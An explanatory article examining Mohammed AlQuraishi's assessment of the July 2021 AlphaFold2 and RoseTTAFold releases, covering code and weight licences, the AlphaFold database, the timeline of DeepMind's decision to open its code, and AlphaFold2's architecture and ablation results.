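# Mohammed AlQuraishi on the July 2021 releases of AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold

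## What was released in July 2021, and who AlQuraishi is

AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold are computer programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, built AlphaFold2 and showed its results in late 2020. RoseTTAFold came from the laboratory of David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington. Both groups published on 15 July 2021, DeepMind in *Nature* and Baker's laboratory in *Science*. A week later, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold2 predictions.

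Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, responded on 25 July with a long blog post, *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. He approved of how DeepMind had handled the release, described the program's design in detail, and estimated how many years university groups would have needed to match it. How far to trust those judgments depends partly on what the two groups released and partly on AlQuraishi's position in the field.

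### Structures, alignments and a blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids (each link is called a residue). The chain folds up in the cell, and its folded shape largely determines what the protein can do. A protein's sequence of amino acids is easy to read, but determining its shape can take a laboratory months or years of work with X-rays or electron microscopes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold2, reports that experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known. Structure prediction computes the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, without the experiment.

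Predicting a protein's structure is a narrower task than explaining how it folds. AlQuraishi stressed this difference in his December 2020 post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. AlphaFold2 gives the final shape of a single chain, but he considered how the chain moves into that shape to be a scientific problem that was still open.

Both programs take in a multiple sequence alignment, or MSA, along with the protein's own sequence. Software builds the alignment by searching databases for relatives of the protein, mostly from other organisms, and lining them up so that each row is a sequence and each column a position in the chain. If residue 20 touches residue 95 in the folded protein, a mutation that makes residue 20 bulkier may spoil the fold unless residue 95 becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together over evolutionary time. Positions whose columns vary together are therefore probably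 close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. For a protein with few known relatives, there is little of this evidence. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences, and that going beyond about 100 brought only small gains.

Researchers test such programs at CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so a program cannot do well by having seen the answers during training. They give out the sequences and compare the predictions with the experimental structures. CASP13 took place in 2018 and CASP14 in 2020.

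CASP's customary score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors superimpose the predicted structure on the real one and find the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

AlQuraishi gave a rough guide to the scores. Random predictions score around 20. A score near 50 means the broad layout of the chain is right, and a score near 70 means the layout is accurate. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right, including the side groups that stick out from the chain.

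AlphaFold2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4, and it gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. AlQuraishi had worried that so high a median might hide some bad failures, so he checked the full distribution and found that five of 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of the five were proteins whose structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often applied to floppy molecules, and three belonged to complexes of several chains, which AlphaFold2 did not attempt to model. Jumper and colleagues give the same result as a distance, reporting a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method, when the worst-placed 5% of residues are left out.

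### AlQuraishi as a witness

AlQuraishi had worked on protein folding for over a decade by then, according to Dynamically Typed, a machine-learning newsletter. His best-known contribution was the recurrent geometric network (RGN). Most programs at the time predicted distances between pairs of residues, then used a separate procedure to search for a shape that fit them. Distances predicted this way can contradict one another, so that no three-dimensional shape satisfies them all. RGN predicted coordinates from the sequence within a single network, so training could adjust every part of it to improve the final structure. This approach is called "end to end", and AlphaFold2 uses it too.

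AlQuraishi claims RGN as the first such model for protein structure, but he hedges the claim because John Ingraham and colleagues built theirs, NEMO, at the same time. The RGN preprint appeared a few months before NEMO's, but NEMO reached final publication first. In his December 2018 post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi reported that RGN had done "not very well" at CASP13. It made little use of the evolutionary evidence that had become valuable, and technical problems had kept him from submitting his original predictions unaltered.

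That post circulated widely and made him, somewhat to his discomfort, a spokesman for the field. He opened his follow-up post on CASP14 by naming other people journalists should consult, including Baker. He also wrote in it that AlphaFold2 had made parts of his research programme obsolete.

By July 2021 AlQuraishi had also refereed DeepMind's papers, as a correction to his July post incidentally shows. He had described a training scheme in which DeepMind stitched together separate fragments of a protein, and a reader wrote in to say that he could not find it in the published article. AlQuraishi checked and explained on 27 July that the scheme was in the manuscript he had reviewed, but DeepMind had dropped it from the final version because the CASP14 system did not use it. He had therefore had a couple of months to think about a design that most of his readers had known for ten days. He was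 also praising work he had helped to vet, which is a reason to check the praise against other evidence.

AlQuraishi had underestimated DeepMind's progress before, which is relevant to his later estimate of the gap between DeepMind and the universities. In December 2020 he recalled that he had expected a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 by CASP15, in 2022, and scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that it had reached about 80, and the actual figure of 92.4 astonished him.

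In 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that the mean score might reach about 85 in four years if the recent trend continued, but that there was no real reason to believe it would continue without new ideas. The late-2020s date was a private expectation that, by his own account, was not in the 2018 post. The trend he described was in free modelling, the CASP category for proteins with novel folds, which is harder than the full set of targets behind the 92.4. *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, includes a chart of the best team's median in that category. The median stayed below 45 up to CASP12, then reached the 50s at CASP13 and the high 80s at CASP14. In free modelling, AlphaFold2 therefore reached roughly the level he had said was possible for 2022 two years early, and it was most of a decade ahead of his expectations only on the full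 set of targets.

Some people on Twitter cited AlQuraishi's 2018 post as a correct prediction, but he replied that it was not. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and AlphaFold2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. But he noticed that 4 ångströms was about right for the second-best group at CASP14, so he had judged the pace of everyone except DeepMind fairly well.

### The two packages

A network like AlphaFold2 consists of code and trained weights, the millions of numbers learned from data. Inference code runs the network with existing weights, while training code produces new ones. Anyone adapting the method to a different problem or studying how it learns needs the training code.

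| | AlphaFold2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | *Nature*, 15 July 2021 | *Science*, 15 July 2021 |
| Inference code | Yes, Apache 2.0 licence | Yes, MIT licence |
| Training code | No | None described in the package |
| Trained weights | Yes, non-commercial use only (CC BY-NC 4.0) | Yes, non-commercial use only (Rosetta-DL licence) |
| Web server | None; an online notebook for single sequences from 22 July | Robetta, with a RoseTTAFold option |
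| Database | AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, 22 July; human predictions under CC BY 4.0 | None; models of selected human proteins accompany the paper |

The DeepMind paper's long supplement describes the system in 32 pseudocode algorithms. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, an Oxford researcher's commentary, called the supplement as detailed as anyone could wish and noted that comments in the code refer to its sections. The Washington paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), reported accuracy close to but below AlphaFold2's. The first public version of its code, RosettaCommons' *RoseTTAFold* (2021), is dated 3 July.

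The licences are more alike than the usual picture of a closed company and an open university suggests. Apache 2.0 and MIT both let anyone use and alter the code, for profit or not. But a drug company could not lawfully use either group's weights commercially, and the code predicts nothing useful without them. According to the installation instructions in RosettaCommons' *RoseTTAFold*, the more accurate version of the program, which builds full models with side groups, also needs PyRosetta, a software package with its own licence. A University of Washington text carried by SciTechDaily described RoseTTAFold as freely available "unlike DeepMind", but that contrast was wrong from 15 July onwards.

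DeepMind later dropped the non-commercial condition. A copy of its repository (Alvarez, *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*) preserves the edit that replaced the condition with CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use the weights if they credit the source. The new terms covered the March 2022 weights file, while the October 2021 file was still under the old terms.

Press reports disagreed about whether outsiders could run AlphaFold2 as released. On the day of publication, Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* (2021), in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge*, mistakenly wrote that other scientists would have to train the network themselves before they could get useful predictions. DeepMind's repository included a script that downloads the trained weights, in a file dated 14 July 2021, for five models from CASP14 and five more that DeepMind had tuned to give extra estimates of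 their own error. Having the weights mattered because DeepMind's training run had occupied 128 of Google's specialised processor cores for about eleven days. A week later, in *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (2021), Kahn wrote that anyone with basic programming skills could download the program and run it.

That is closer, but the job was harder than it sounds. The program builds its alignments from sequence databases that were a 428-gigabyte download and took up 2.2 terabytes once unpacked. DeepMind tested the setup on a rented machine with a top-end graphics processor and a three-terabyte disk. Most biologists didn't have to do any of this, because they could use the online notebook and, later, the database.

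Outsiders could not retrain AlphaFold2, however. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024), a paper AlQuraishi co-wrote about an open reproduction of the program, confirms that DeepMind released neither the training code nor the costly alignment data that training requires. One reader of AlQuraishi's July post pointed out that if the weights biologists downloaded differed from those in the AlphaFold2 paper, nobody outside DeepMind could check the training code to find out how. AlQuraishi agreed that this would probably be an ongoing concern.

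### The database on 22 July

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database opened with about 350,000 predicted structures. They covered the human proteome (the full set of proteins that human genes encode) and the proteomes of 20 other organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly, *E. coli* and the malaria parasite. EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) announced a plan to pass 100 million structures within months. A DeepMind researcher told Kahn that the first 350,000 had taken about 48 hours to compute. The human proteins alone took 930 days of graphics-processor time, so if both figures are right, DeepMind ran hundreds of processors at once. Few university groups could have run the released code on that scale.

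AlphaFold2 estimates the accuracy of its prediction for each residue with a score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone is generally right, and above 90, most side chains are too. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that 58% of human residues scored above 70 and 36% scored above 90. Experimentally determined structures had covered 17% of human residues.

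All three figures are percentages of residues, but Kahn mistakenly reported them as percentages of proteins. The difference matters because one long protein can contain both a core predicted with confidence and a long stretch predicted with little. Counted by protein, 98.5% of human proteins got some prediction, and 43.8% got a confident one over at least three quarters of their length. Before the database, 35% of human proteins had an entry in the public archive of experimental structures, often for only a fragment.

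*The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, an independent analysis, puts 39% of residues above a confidence score of 90 and a further 24% between 70 and 90. These figures are slightly higher than DeepMind's because they are percentages of the residues with predictions, not of all human residues. DeepMind had skipped proteins of more than 2,700 residues, so its predictions covered only 92.5% of the total. Its figure of 58% of all residues above 70 is therefore equivalent to 63% of those with predictions, which matches the independent analysis.

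A low pLDDT score can mean that a stretch of protein has no fixed shape on its own, rather than that the program failed. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% to 50% of residues in human proteins are in such stretches. They found that low pLDDT identifies these stretches about as well as the best programs built for the purpose, and they advise users to read long runs below 50 as a prediction of disorder and to ignore the ribbon-like shape on the screen.

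## Did DeepMind open AlphaFold2 because of RoseTTAFold?

AlQuraishi thought in December 2020 that DeepMind had shared too little about AlphaFold2, and he disliked having to say so. DeepMind had presented it in a short talk at the CASP14 conference on 1 December. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes a talk that "barely resembled a methods talk", because it offered ideas and hints but almost no detail. At CASP13, two years earlier, DeepMind had given two talks on the first AlphaFold, detailed enough for many groups to reproduce its results right away. Its researchers had also answered questions freely at a poster session, and people left feeling they had gained some good colleagues.

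AlQuraishi feared that CASP14 had left a different impression, and he doubted this had been necessary, because DeepMind was so far ahead that it was sure of a journal cover and might one day win a Nobel Prize. (Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared one with Baker in 2024.) He warned that withholding details could "poison the well of goodwill".

The rest of that post shows how little information he had. He estimated the number of processing steps by looking closely at DeepMind's slides, and he could not tell how the network got from predicted distances to three-dimensional coordinates. Hassabis had said that a single prediction required 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours or days, and AlQuraishi could infer nothing about the design that explained so much computing. He also guessed that the last stage resembled a published type of network, the SE(3)-equivariant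 transformer, which handles rotations in space consistently. In July he conceded that this guess "had little merit".

In December, AlQuraishi hoped that DeepMind would publish a proper paper and post a preprint before peer review so that others could read it sooner. On 25 July, he wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that he was "very happy with how DeepMind handled this". In the ten days before that post, DeepMind had published the method with a long supplement, the code and the trained weights, followed by the human proteome paper and the database. People were already adapting the code in ways that interested him.

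DeepMind never posted a preprint of the method, so the field waited seven and a half months for the details, and AlQuraishi did not bring this up again in July. But DeepMind did release its code, which he had not asked for in December. He judged DeepMind by the norms of academic communication, under which other scientists should be able to check a result and build on it. He did not weigh the risk of misuse in either post.

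### How the story of a forced hand arose

The months without a published method were hard on other researchers. Baker described "a fair amount of doom and gloom" among academics to Ewen Callaway of *Nature*, in a story Portside reprinted as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. Baker did not see how to continue when someone had solved the problem he worked on without disclosing how. Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher and later first author of the RoseTTAFold paper, felt as if she had lost her job. But Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* describes her reaction as a mixture of dread and excitement, and she told Callaway that the talk had given her ideas she couldn't wait to try.

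Baek and colleagues list five advances that they took from the talk:

- The network starts from the raw alignment of related sequences, where earlier programs started from statistics computed from it.
- It uses attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of the chain influence each other directly.
- It passes information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances.
- It refines the atomic coordinates themselves.
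- Training is end to end, as in AlQuraishi's RGN.

They tried many ways of connecting these parts "in the absence of a published method". Their first success was a network with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, which did considerably better than the laboratory's own CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, and this became RoseTTAFold. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told *Science*, and GeekWire repeated the remark.

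AlQuraishi's complaint therefore needs some qualification. The talk contained enough for a strong laboratory to come close to AlphaFold2 in about six months, but not enough to match it, and the Washington paper shows some of what was missing. Baek and colleagues used a published SE(3)-equivariant transformer, of the type AlQuraishi had guessed at, while DeepMind had built a different mechanism. They also compared their program's speed, about ten minutes on one graphics processor after the database search, with DeepMind's reported use of several processors for days. On the day that comparison appeared in *Science*, DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold2 that took minutes to hours. Jumper said it was about 16 times as fast as the CASP14 version, according to the story in Portside.

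DeepMind's talk clearly influenced RoseTTAFold. In the popular account, Baker's laboratory also influenced DeepMind, by forcing it to open its code. AlQuraishi attributed this account only to "people", but it is easy to see how they arrived at it. UW Medicine's press release of 15 July, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, told scientists that their months of waiting were over, thanks to the Washington team. A TechCrunch article carried by DP Tribune said the Washington work had "at least partly mooted" the worry that DeepMind would keep its method secret. A post on the forum of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, introduced a *WIRED* article as the story of a race between the two groups to give scientists something to build on.

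None of these statements claims that DeepMind changed its plans. But a reader who knew that RoseTTAFold had come out first, and that DeepMind's code had followed within weeks, could easily infer that it had.

AlQuraishi found the suggestion that DeepMind opened AlphaFold2 because of RoseTTAFold "humorous". He wrote that opening the code was "in fact DeepMind's plan well before RoseTTAFold was preprinted". The Foldit thread quotes this sentence in reply to the story of the race.

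### What the dates rule out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2020 | DeepMind gives its short talk at CASP14 and promises a paper and access to the software |
| 11 May 2021 | DeepMind submits the AlphaFold2 paper to *Nature* |
| 15 May | RoseTTAFold enters CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction servers |
| 15 June | Baker's laboratory posts the RoseTTAFold preprint; its web server opens the same month |
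| 18 June | Hassabis announces that the paper is under review and that open-source code will come with it |
| 1–3 July | Baker's laboratory puts RoseTTAFold's code online |
| 15 July | Both papers appear; DeepMind releases code and weights |
| 22 July | DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute open the database |

DeepMind submitted its paper five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint and four days before RoseTTAFold began its first listed blind test, so it did not decide to publish the method in response to RoseTTAFold. The submission date is much weaker evidence about why DeepMind released the code, because a company can describe a method in a journal without releasing working code.

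In December, DeepMind promised to make the software available to researchers but "said little else", in Callaway's summary. That could have meant a public release of the code, a web server, or access for chosen partners. DeepMind was already making predictions for selected groups, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in Geneva. The promise also had no date, and Baker's laboratory could not plan its research around it.

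The 18 June announcement is the best evidence for the popular account. Hassabis made it three days after the preprint, and it is the first clear public commitment to open-source code in this sequence. The preprint probably influenced when he spoke, but it may not have influenced the decision to release the code. He described the paper as already under review, which the submission date confirms, and said DeepMind was preparing the code to go with it. The announcement doesn't show whether that plan was months old or three days old.

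Some indirect evidence suggests that DeepMind planned the release before the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared. The program it released was much faster than the one it had used at CASP14. It is very unlikely that its engineers did all of this work in the four weeks between the preprint and the release, though no dated document shows when they started.

DeepMind had also applied for patents. Jumper and colleagues disclose seven pending applications on machine learning for protein structure prediction, and the international one has a 2020 application number. A patent applicant has to describe the invention, and the patent office eventually publishes the description. DeepMind was therefore not relying on secrecy alone to protect its work, although a patent application does not have to include usable code.

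The database also suggests that DeepMind was already planning for openness before the RoseTTAFold preprint. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues wrote their paper on the human proteome with researchers at the European Bioinformatics Institute, and it went through peer review before it appeared on 22 July. Arranging that collaboration, writing the paper and getting it through review would have been difficult in the five weeks after the preprint. DeepMind could have computed the structures in that time, since the first 350,000 reportedly took about 48 hours.

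The journal may also have influenced the release. *Nature*'s reporting form, which accompanies the AlphaFold2 paper, requires authors to make software available to editors and referees when it is central to a paper and not yet published. It also strongly encourages them to deposit the code publicly. On the form, DeepMind's researchers promised to release the source code, trained weights and inference script on publication. They last updated the form on 11 July, after RoseTTAFold's code was already out, so it doesn't show whether they made that promise before or after RoseTTAFold's release.

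Encouragement from a journal does not guarantee a release. *Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold3 without code in 2024. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind promised to open it only after scientists objected. That reversal came three years later and under different commercial conditions, but it makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that outside pressure affected DeepMind in 2021.

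### How much a referee could know

There is a gap in the public record between DeepMind's promise of unspecified "software" in December and its promise of open-source code on 18 June. AlQuraishi's testimony concerns that period. He certainly had access to the manuscript, because *Nature* thanks him as one of three named referees in a note printed with the paper by Jumper and colleagues. On 25 July he wrote that he had been thinking about the design for "the past couple of months", so he probably had the manuscript by late May, about three weeks before the preprint. Given *Nature*'s rules on software, a referee at that stage would have had good reason to look at what DeepMind planned to do with the code.

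He had also publicly criticised DeepMind's secrecy, which makes it less likely that he was covering for the company. The other two referees were Charlotte Deane and Yang Zhang, who led one of the strongest rival groups at CASP. Either of them could have contradicted him if the manuscript had contained no plan to release code.

AlQuraishi's mistake about the dropped training scheme is reassuring on the question of the code, which depends on what DeepMind intended before the preprint. He was evidently remembering the manuscript he had refereed.

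Still, this rests on one person's parenthetical remark. He did not quote the manuscript, give a date for the plan, or say whether he had learned of it from the paper, the editors or someone at DeepMind. A referee also could not see why the company had made its decision, or how firm it was. DeepMind could have told *Nature* in May that it would release the code while still arguing internally about the weights, the licence and the date.

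AlQuraishi is therefore probably right that the plan to open the code came before the preprint. His testimony fits the dates, and the popular account is true only if DeepMind made a large decision very quickly and left no trace of it. But RoseTTAFold could still have put pressure on how DeepMind carried out the plan. By late June, scientists could use a program nearly as good as AlphaFold2 through a website. Baker told Callaway that around 500 people had submitted more than 5,000 proteins to it by mid-July. DeepMind now lost some of its lead among users with each week of delay, and secrecy protected less than it had in December.

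RoseTTAFold could have led DeepMind to publish sooner, or to release more than it first intended. *Nature* put the AlphaFold2 paper online as an unedited manuscript on the same day that *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper, which suggests some hurry. But the journals also influenced those dates, and nobody has produced an earlier DeepMind schedule to compare them with. It is just as hard to tell whether RoseTTAFold influenced the terms of the release. DeepMind restricted the weights to non-commercial use, as Baker's laboratory did, but that similarity alone doesn't show whether one group was following the other.

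### Versions and training code

AlQuraishi's approval did not mean that he considered every question about disclosure settled. In the comments under *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, his explanation of the dropped training scheme prompted a reader to raise the missing training code. The reader suspected that the released models, or the ones behind the database, might include other undocumented changes, and wanted DeepMind to publish a document tracking how its current models differed from the paper. The reader called this "vital" because biologists were receiving the models as finished products and would base experiments on them.

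AlQuraishi expected this to be a "running concern". According to the database's website, the structures would change as DeepMind developed newer versions of AlphaFold, and he did not know how often the company would publish on those versions.

DeepMind had documented some changes. Jumper and colleagues mention the extra models with error estimates and explain that they stopped averaging over repeated runs for most predictions because it made almost no difference to accuracy. These notes covered the July 2021 models but could not cover models that DeepMind had yet to train. A biologist who designed an experiment around a structure from the database might later find that a different one had replaced it, with no published explanation.

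## What the published method showed AlQuraishi

AlQuraishi wrote his July post for readers who had already studied DeepMind's paper, so he skipped the overview, but his arguments depend on how the parts of AlphaFold2 fit together. Two tables of numbers describe the protein, and a long stack of layers called the evoformer updates them. A shorter stack, the structure module, then produces the atomic coordinates. The network runs again on its own output, a step DeepMind calls recycling.

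### From alignment to coordinates

The first table, the MSA representation, has the same rows and columns as the alignment. The second, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions, so the table for a protein of 256 residues has 65,536 entries. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. AlphaFold2 can also use templates, which are known structures of related proteins, when the database search finds any.

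The evoformer has 48 blocks, each with its own weights, and every block updates both tables. It updates the MSA representation by attention. Each position produces a query (roughly, a description of the information useful to it), a key (a description of the information it holds) and a value (the information itself). The better one position's query matches another's key, the more of the second position's value flows to the first. The pair representation adjusts these matches, so positions that it marks as related can exchange more. The MSA representation is also used to update the pair representation. For positions i and j, the block multiplies columns i and j of the MSA representation row by row, combines the products across all the sequences, and adds the result to the pair entry. This is a learned version of the older idea that columns which vary together belong to residues that touch.

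Pair entries also update one another, in triangles. Distances between three points in space have to satisfy the triangle inequality:

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

Each block therefore updates the entry for i and j from the entries that link i and j to a third residue k, for every possible k. AlQuraishi drew a general lesson from this in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. His group and others had been trying to enforce the inequality mathematically, whereas DeepMind just made it easy for the three entries to exchange information and let the network learn the constraint.

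The structure module treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms that can move and turn independently of its neighbours. It starts with all the triangles at the same point, facing the same way. In each of eight rounds, which share one set of weights, it calculates a shift and a rotation for every triangle. The chain often breaks during these rounds, and Jumper and colleagues allowed this because it lets the module correct every part of the protein at once. A conventional physics calculation repairs the remaining broken bonds at the end, but it doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

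Each round begins with invariant point attention, or IPA, which adds geometry to ordinary attention. Every residue generates several points in space, positioned relative to its own triangle. In simplified form, the score that decides how much residue i takes from residue j is:

score(i, j) = query–key match + bias from pair entry (i, j) − γ × Σ ‖query point of i − key point of j‖²

Here γ is a learned weight, and the sum runs over the points. The last term can only lower the score, so a residue gives little attention to the others unless their key points land close to its query points. The attention is "invariant" because turning the whole protein moves all the points together without changing the distances between them. As an example that he called speculation, AlQuraishi described a catalytic triad, three residues in an enzyme that must sit in a precise arrangement. One residue could put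 its query points where the other two should be and so detect whether they are there.

Recycling feeds the network's output back in as input, up to three more times, so a prediction can pass through 4 × 48 = 192 evoformer blocks. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) reports that three iterations are typically enough for well-folded proteins and that further ones add little to the program's confidence.

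To see what happens in between, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module for each evoformer block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a CASP14 target of 408 residues, the network found the structure within the first few blocks. For Orf8, a coronavirus protein of only 106 residues, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its full depth. AlQuraishi concluded that the evoformer is always refining. During training it may receive a nearly complete template or no structural information at all, so it has to learn to improve whatever it gets.

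### The guesses of December 2020

AlQuraishi got AlphaFold2's general design right from a short talk and some slides. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he guessed that the network passed information between the alignment and a map of distances a few hundred times, then refined a three-dimensional structure in about ten steps. The true numbers were 192 and eight. He was too optimistic about proteins with few relatives, because he thought AlphaFold2's accuracy was "almost entirely decoupled" from the depth of the alignment. The paper reported that accuracy fell sharply when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

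AlQuraishi later said his guess about the three-dimensional attention had little merit. The published SE(3)-equivariant transformer builds its filters from spherical harmonics, functions that describe patterns on a sphere's surface. IPA uses simpler tools, giving each residue its own frame of reference and converting points between that frame and a shared one. AlQuraishi thought the inspiration was the Structured Transformer, an earlier network by John Ingraham and colleagues that stores a protein's geometry in the links of a graph. But he was a little hard on himself in retracting his guess, because he had written in December that DeepMind was unlikely, given the timing, to have used exactly the published transformer, and that only the idea was probably similar.

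AlQuraishi was most surprised by where AlphaFold2's coordinates come from. He had assumed that the system somehow converted a table of distances into a chain, which is awkward to do. His own RGN avoided that step by working along the chain, but networks of that kind have trouble connecting residues that are far apart in the sequence.

The structure module makes no such conversion and computes each residue's shift and rotation from that residue's entry in the first row of the MSA representation, which began as the protein's own sequence. AlQuraishi called the line of pseudocode that does this the most important in the paper. He suspected that the network uses the pair table as a kind of memory for working out relations between distant residues, and keeps the resulting structure in the row.

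This describes a stripped-down AlphaFold2 better than the full one. The row holds the final answer in both versions, and when DeepMind removed IPA, the network produced coordinates from the row alone. In the full program, which is the one biologists use, the two-dimensional pair table also enters every round of the structure module through IPA. Jumper and colleagues describe this as the main way the table controls the structure. AlQuraishi acknowledged this exception.

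The last puzzle was why a prediction had needed 5 to 40 graphics processors for hours or days. In July, AlQuraishi's answer was that the computation grows with the cube of the protein's length. The triangle updates scale this way because a protein of N residues has N² pairs, and each pair has about N possible third residues. DeepMind trained the network on fragments of 256 and later 384 residues, but it predicts whole proteins. A protein of 2,048 residues is eight times as long as a 256-residue fragment, so by this rule it needs 8³ = 512 times as much computation.

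Jumper and colleagues give timings for one model on one graphics processor:

| Length | CASP14 settings | Without ensembling |
|---|---|---|
| 256 residues | 4.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 384 residues | 9.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,500 residues | 18 hours | 2.1 hours |

From the shortest protein to the longest, the length grows about 9.8 times and the time grows 225 times under the CASP14 settings. Purely cubic growth would give about 930 times. The measured growth is therefore between quadratic and cubic, presumably because the time taken by other parts of the network grows more slowly with length.

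Length also explains little of the compute needed for ordinary proteins. Going from 256 to 384 residues should multiply the compute by 3.4 at most. Repetition was a bigger factor for proteins of that size. At CASP14, DeepMind used what it calls ensembling, running the main part of the network several times on different random samples of the alignment, which made each prediction eight times slower. It also ran five separately trained models and kept the most confident result. Together, ensembling and the five models multiplied the compute by about 40.

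AlQuraishi had come close to this in December, when he wrote that nothing in the design could justify so much computing unless DeepMind was starting each prediction from many random seeds. The number of processors makes sense too. DeepMind requested four for a 2,500-residue protein to get enough memory, so running five models at the same time would use 20.

### IPA, recycling and the reader's objection

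DeepMind's ablations, in which it removed parts of the system and measured the effect, gave AlQuraishi another surprise. Jumper and colleagues compared nine reduced networks with the average of three baseline networks. They used two test sets: 87 protein domains from CASP14, scored by GDT, and 2,261 recent chains from the public archive for which there were few useful templates. They scored the chains by lDDT-Cα, which measures how well the distances between nearby residues match the experiment (pLDDT is AlphaFold2's own estimate of it). The figure lists the nine in this order:

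- no templates
- no training task of predicting distances
- no raw alignment, only pairwise statistics from it
- no IPA, with coordinates taken directly from the row
- no training task of filling in hidden parts of the alignment
- no recycling
- no triangle updates, biasing or gating, only a plainer form of attention
- no training signal from the final structure to the rest of the network
- neither IPA nor recycling

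The axes for the results extend to losses of about 20 points for GDT and 4 for lDDT-Cα. Even the worst ablations therefore lowered scores by only a few points out of 100 on the large set of ordinary proteins, though they lowered them much more on CASP's harder targets.

AlQuraishi found it "shocking" that removing IPA had so little effect. Researchers had spent years on networks that handle rotations properly, yet a version of AlphaFold2 that wrote out coordinates in one fixed orientation did almost as well. His explanation was that IPA and recycling can each compensate for the loss of the other. Removing IPA does little harm while recycling remains, and by his reading performance is also "nearly unperturbed" when recycling is removed and IPA remains. Only removing both hurts performance considerably. Recycling sends the protein through the 48-block evoformer up to four times, while IPA has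 just eight light layers, so he concluded that IPA was far more efficient at late refinement.

This confused a reader who had checked the figure. The reader agreed that removing IPA did little but said that removing recycling made the lDDT score "drop a lot". AlQuraishi did not reply in the comments.

The reader is right. Removing recycling alone lowers accuracy visibly more than removing IPA alone, even if "a lot" means a few points on this scale. According to the paper's main text, recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". In the slides for his 2024 Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper answered the question of which parts had mattered with "All of it" and listed recycling among them.

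Part of AlQuraishi's explanation still holds. Removing IPA does little harm if recycling stays, while removing both causes a large loss of accuracy, which suggests that their functions overlap. But his argument about efficiency requires IPA to replace recycling with almost no loss of accuracy, and it doesn't. The ablation also can't show that IPA does nothing in the full program, because DeepMind trained the network without IPA from the start, so its other parts could have learned to compensate.

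AlQuraishi still saw value in IPA because he expected spatial reasoning to matter more as the field moved from single chains to complexes. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a review he wrote with Nazim Bouatta and Peter Sorger of Harvard Medical School, appeared four days after the post. It lists the handling of rotations among four features central to the program's success. The ablations support the importance of that feature less strongly than the review suggests, at least for single chains.

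### Engineering and computing power

Before reading the paper, AlQuraishi expected that DeepMind had used its huge computing resources to brute-force problems that other groups would have to solve cleverly. He came to think the truth was "almost exactly the opposite", and that the achievement was software and machine-learning engineering that made brute force unnecessary.

AlphaFold2 lets each entry in the pair table attend only to entries that share a residue with it. For a 256-residue crop, the table has 65,536 entries, and letting them all attend to each other would take about 4.3 billion comparisons. The restriction cuts this to about 17 million per attention operation.

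Another of AlQuraishi's examples is gradient stopping. Training a network involves working backwards from the error through every step of the calculation, which takes a lot of memory and time. With recycling, this would normally include every pass. DeepMind picks the number of passes at random for each training example and works backwards through only the last one. The network still learns to get the structure right early, because any pass might be the last. AlQuraishi also praised the careful choice of starting weights, which Jumper's slides list among the ideas that contributed.

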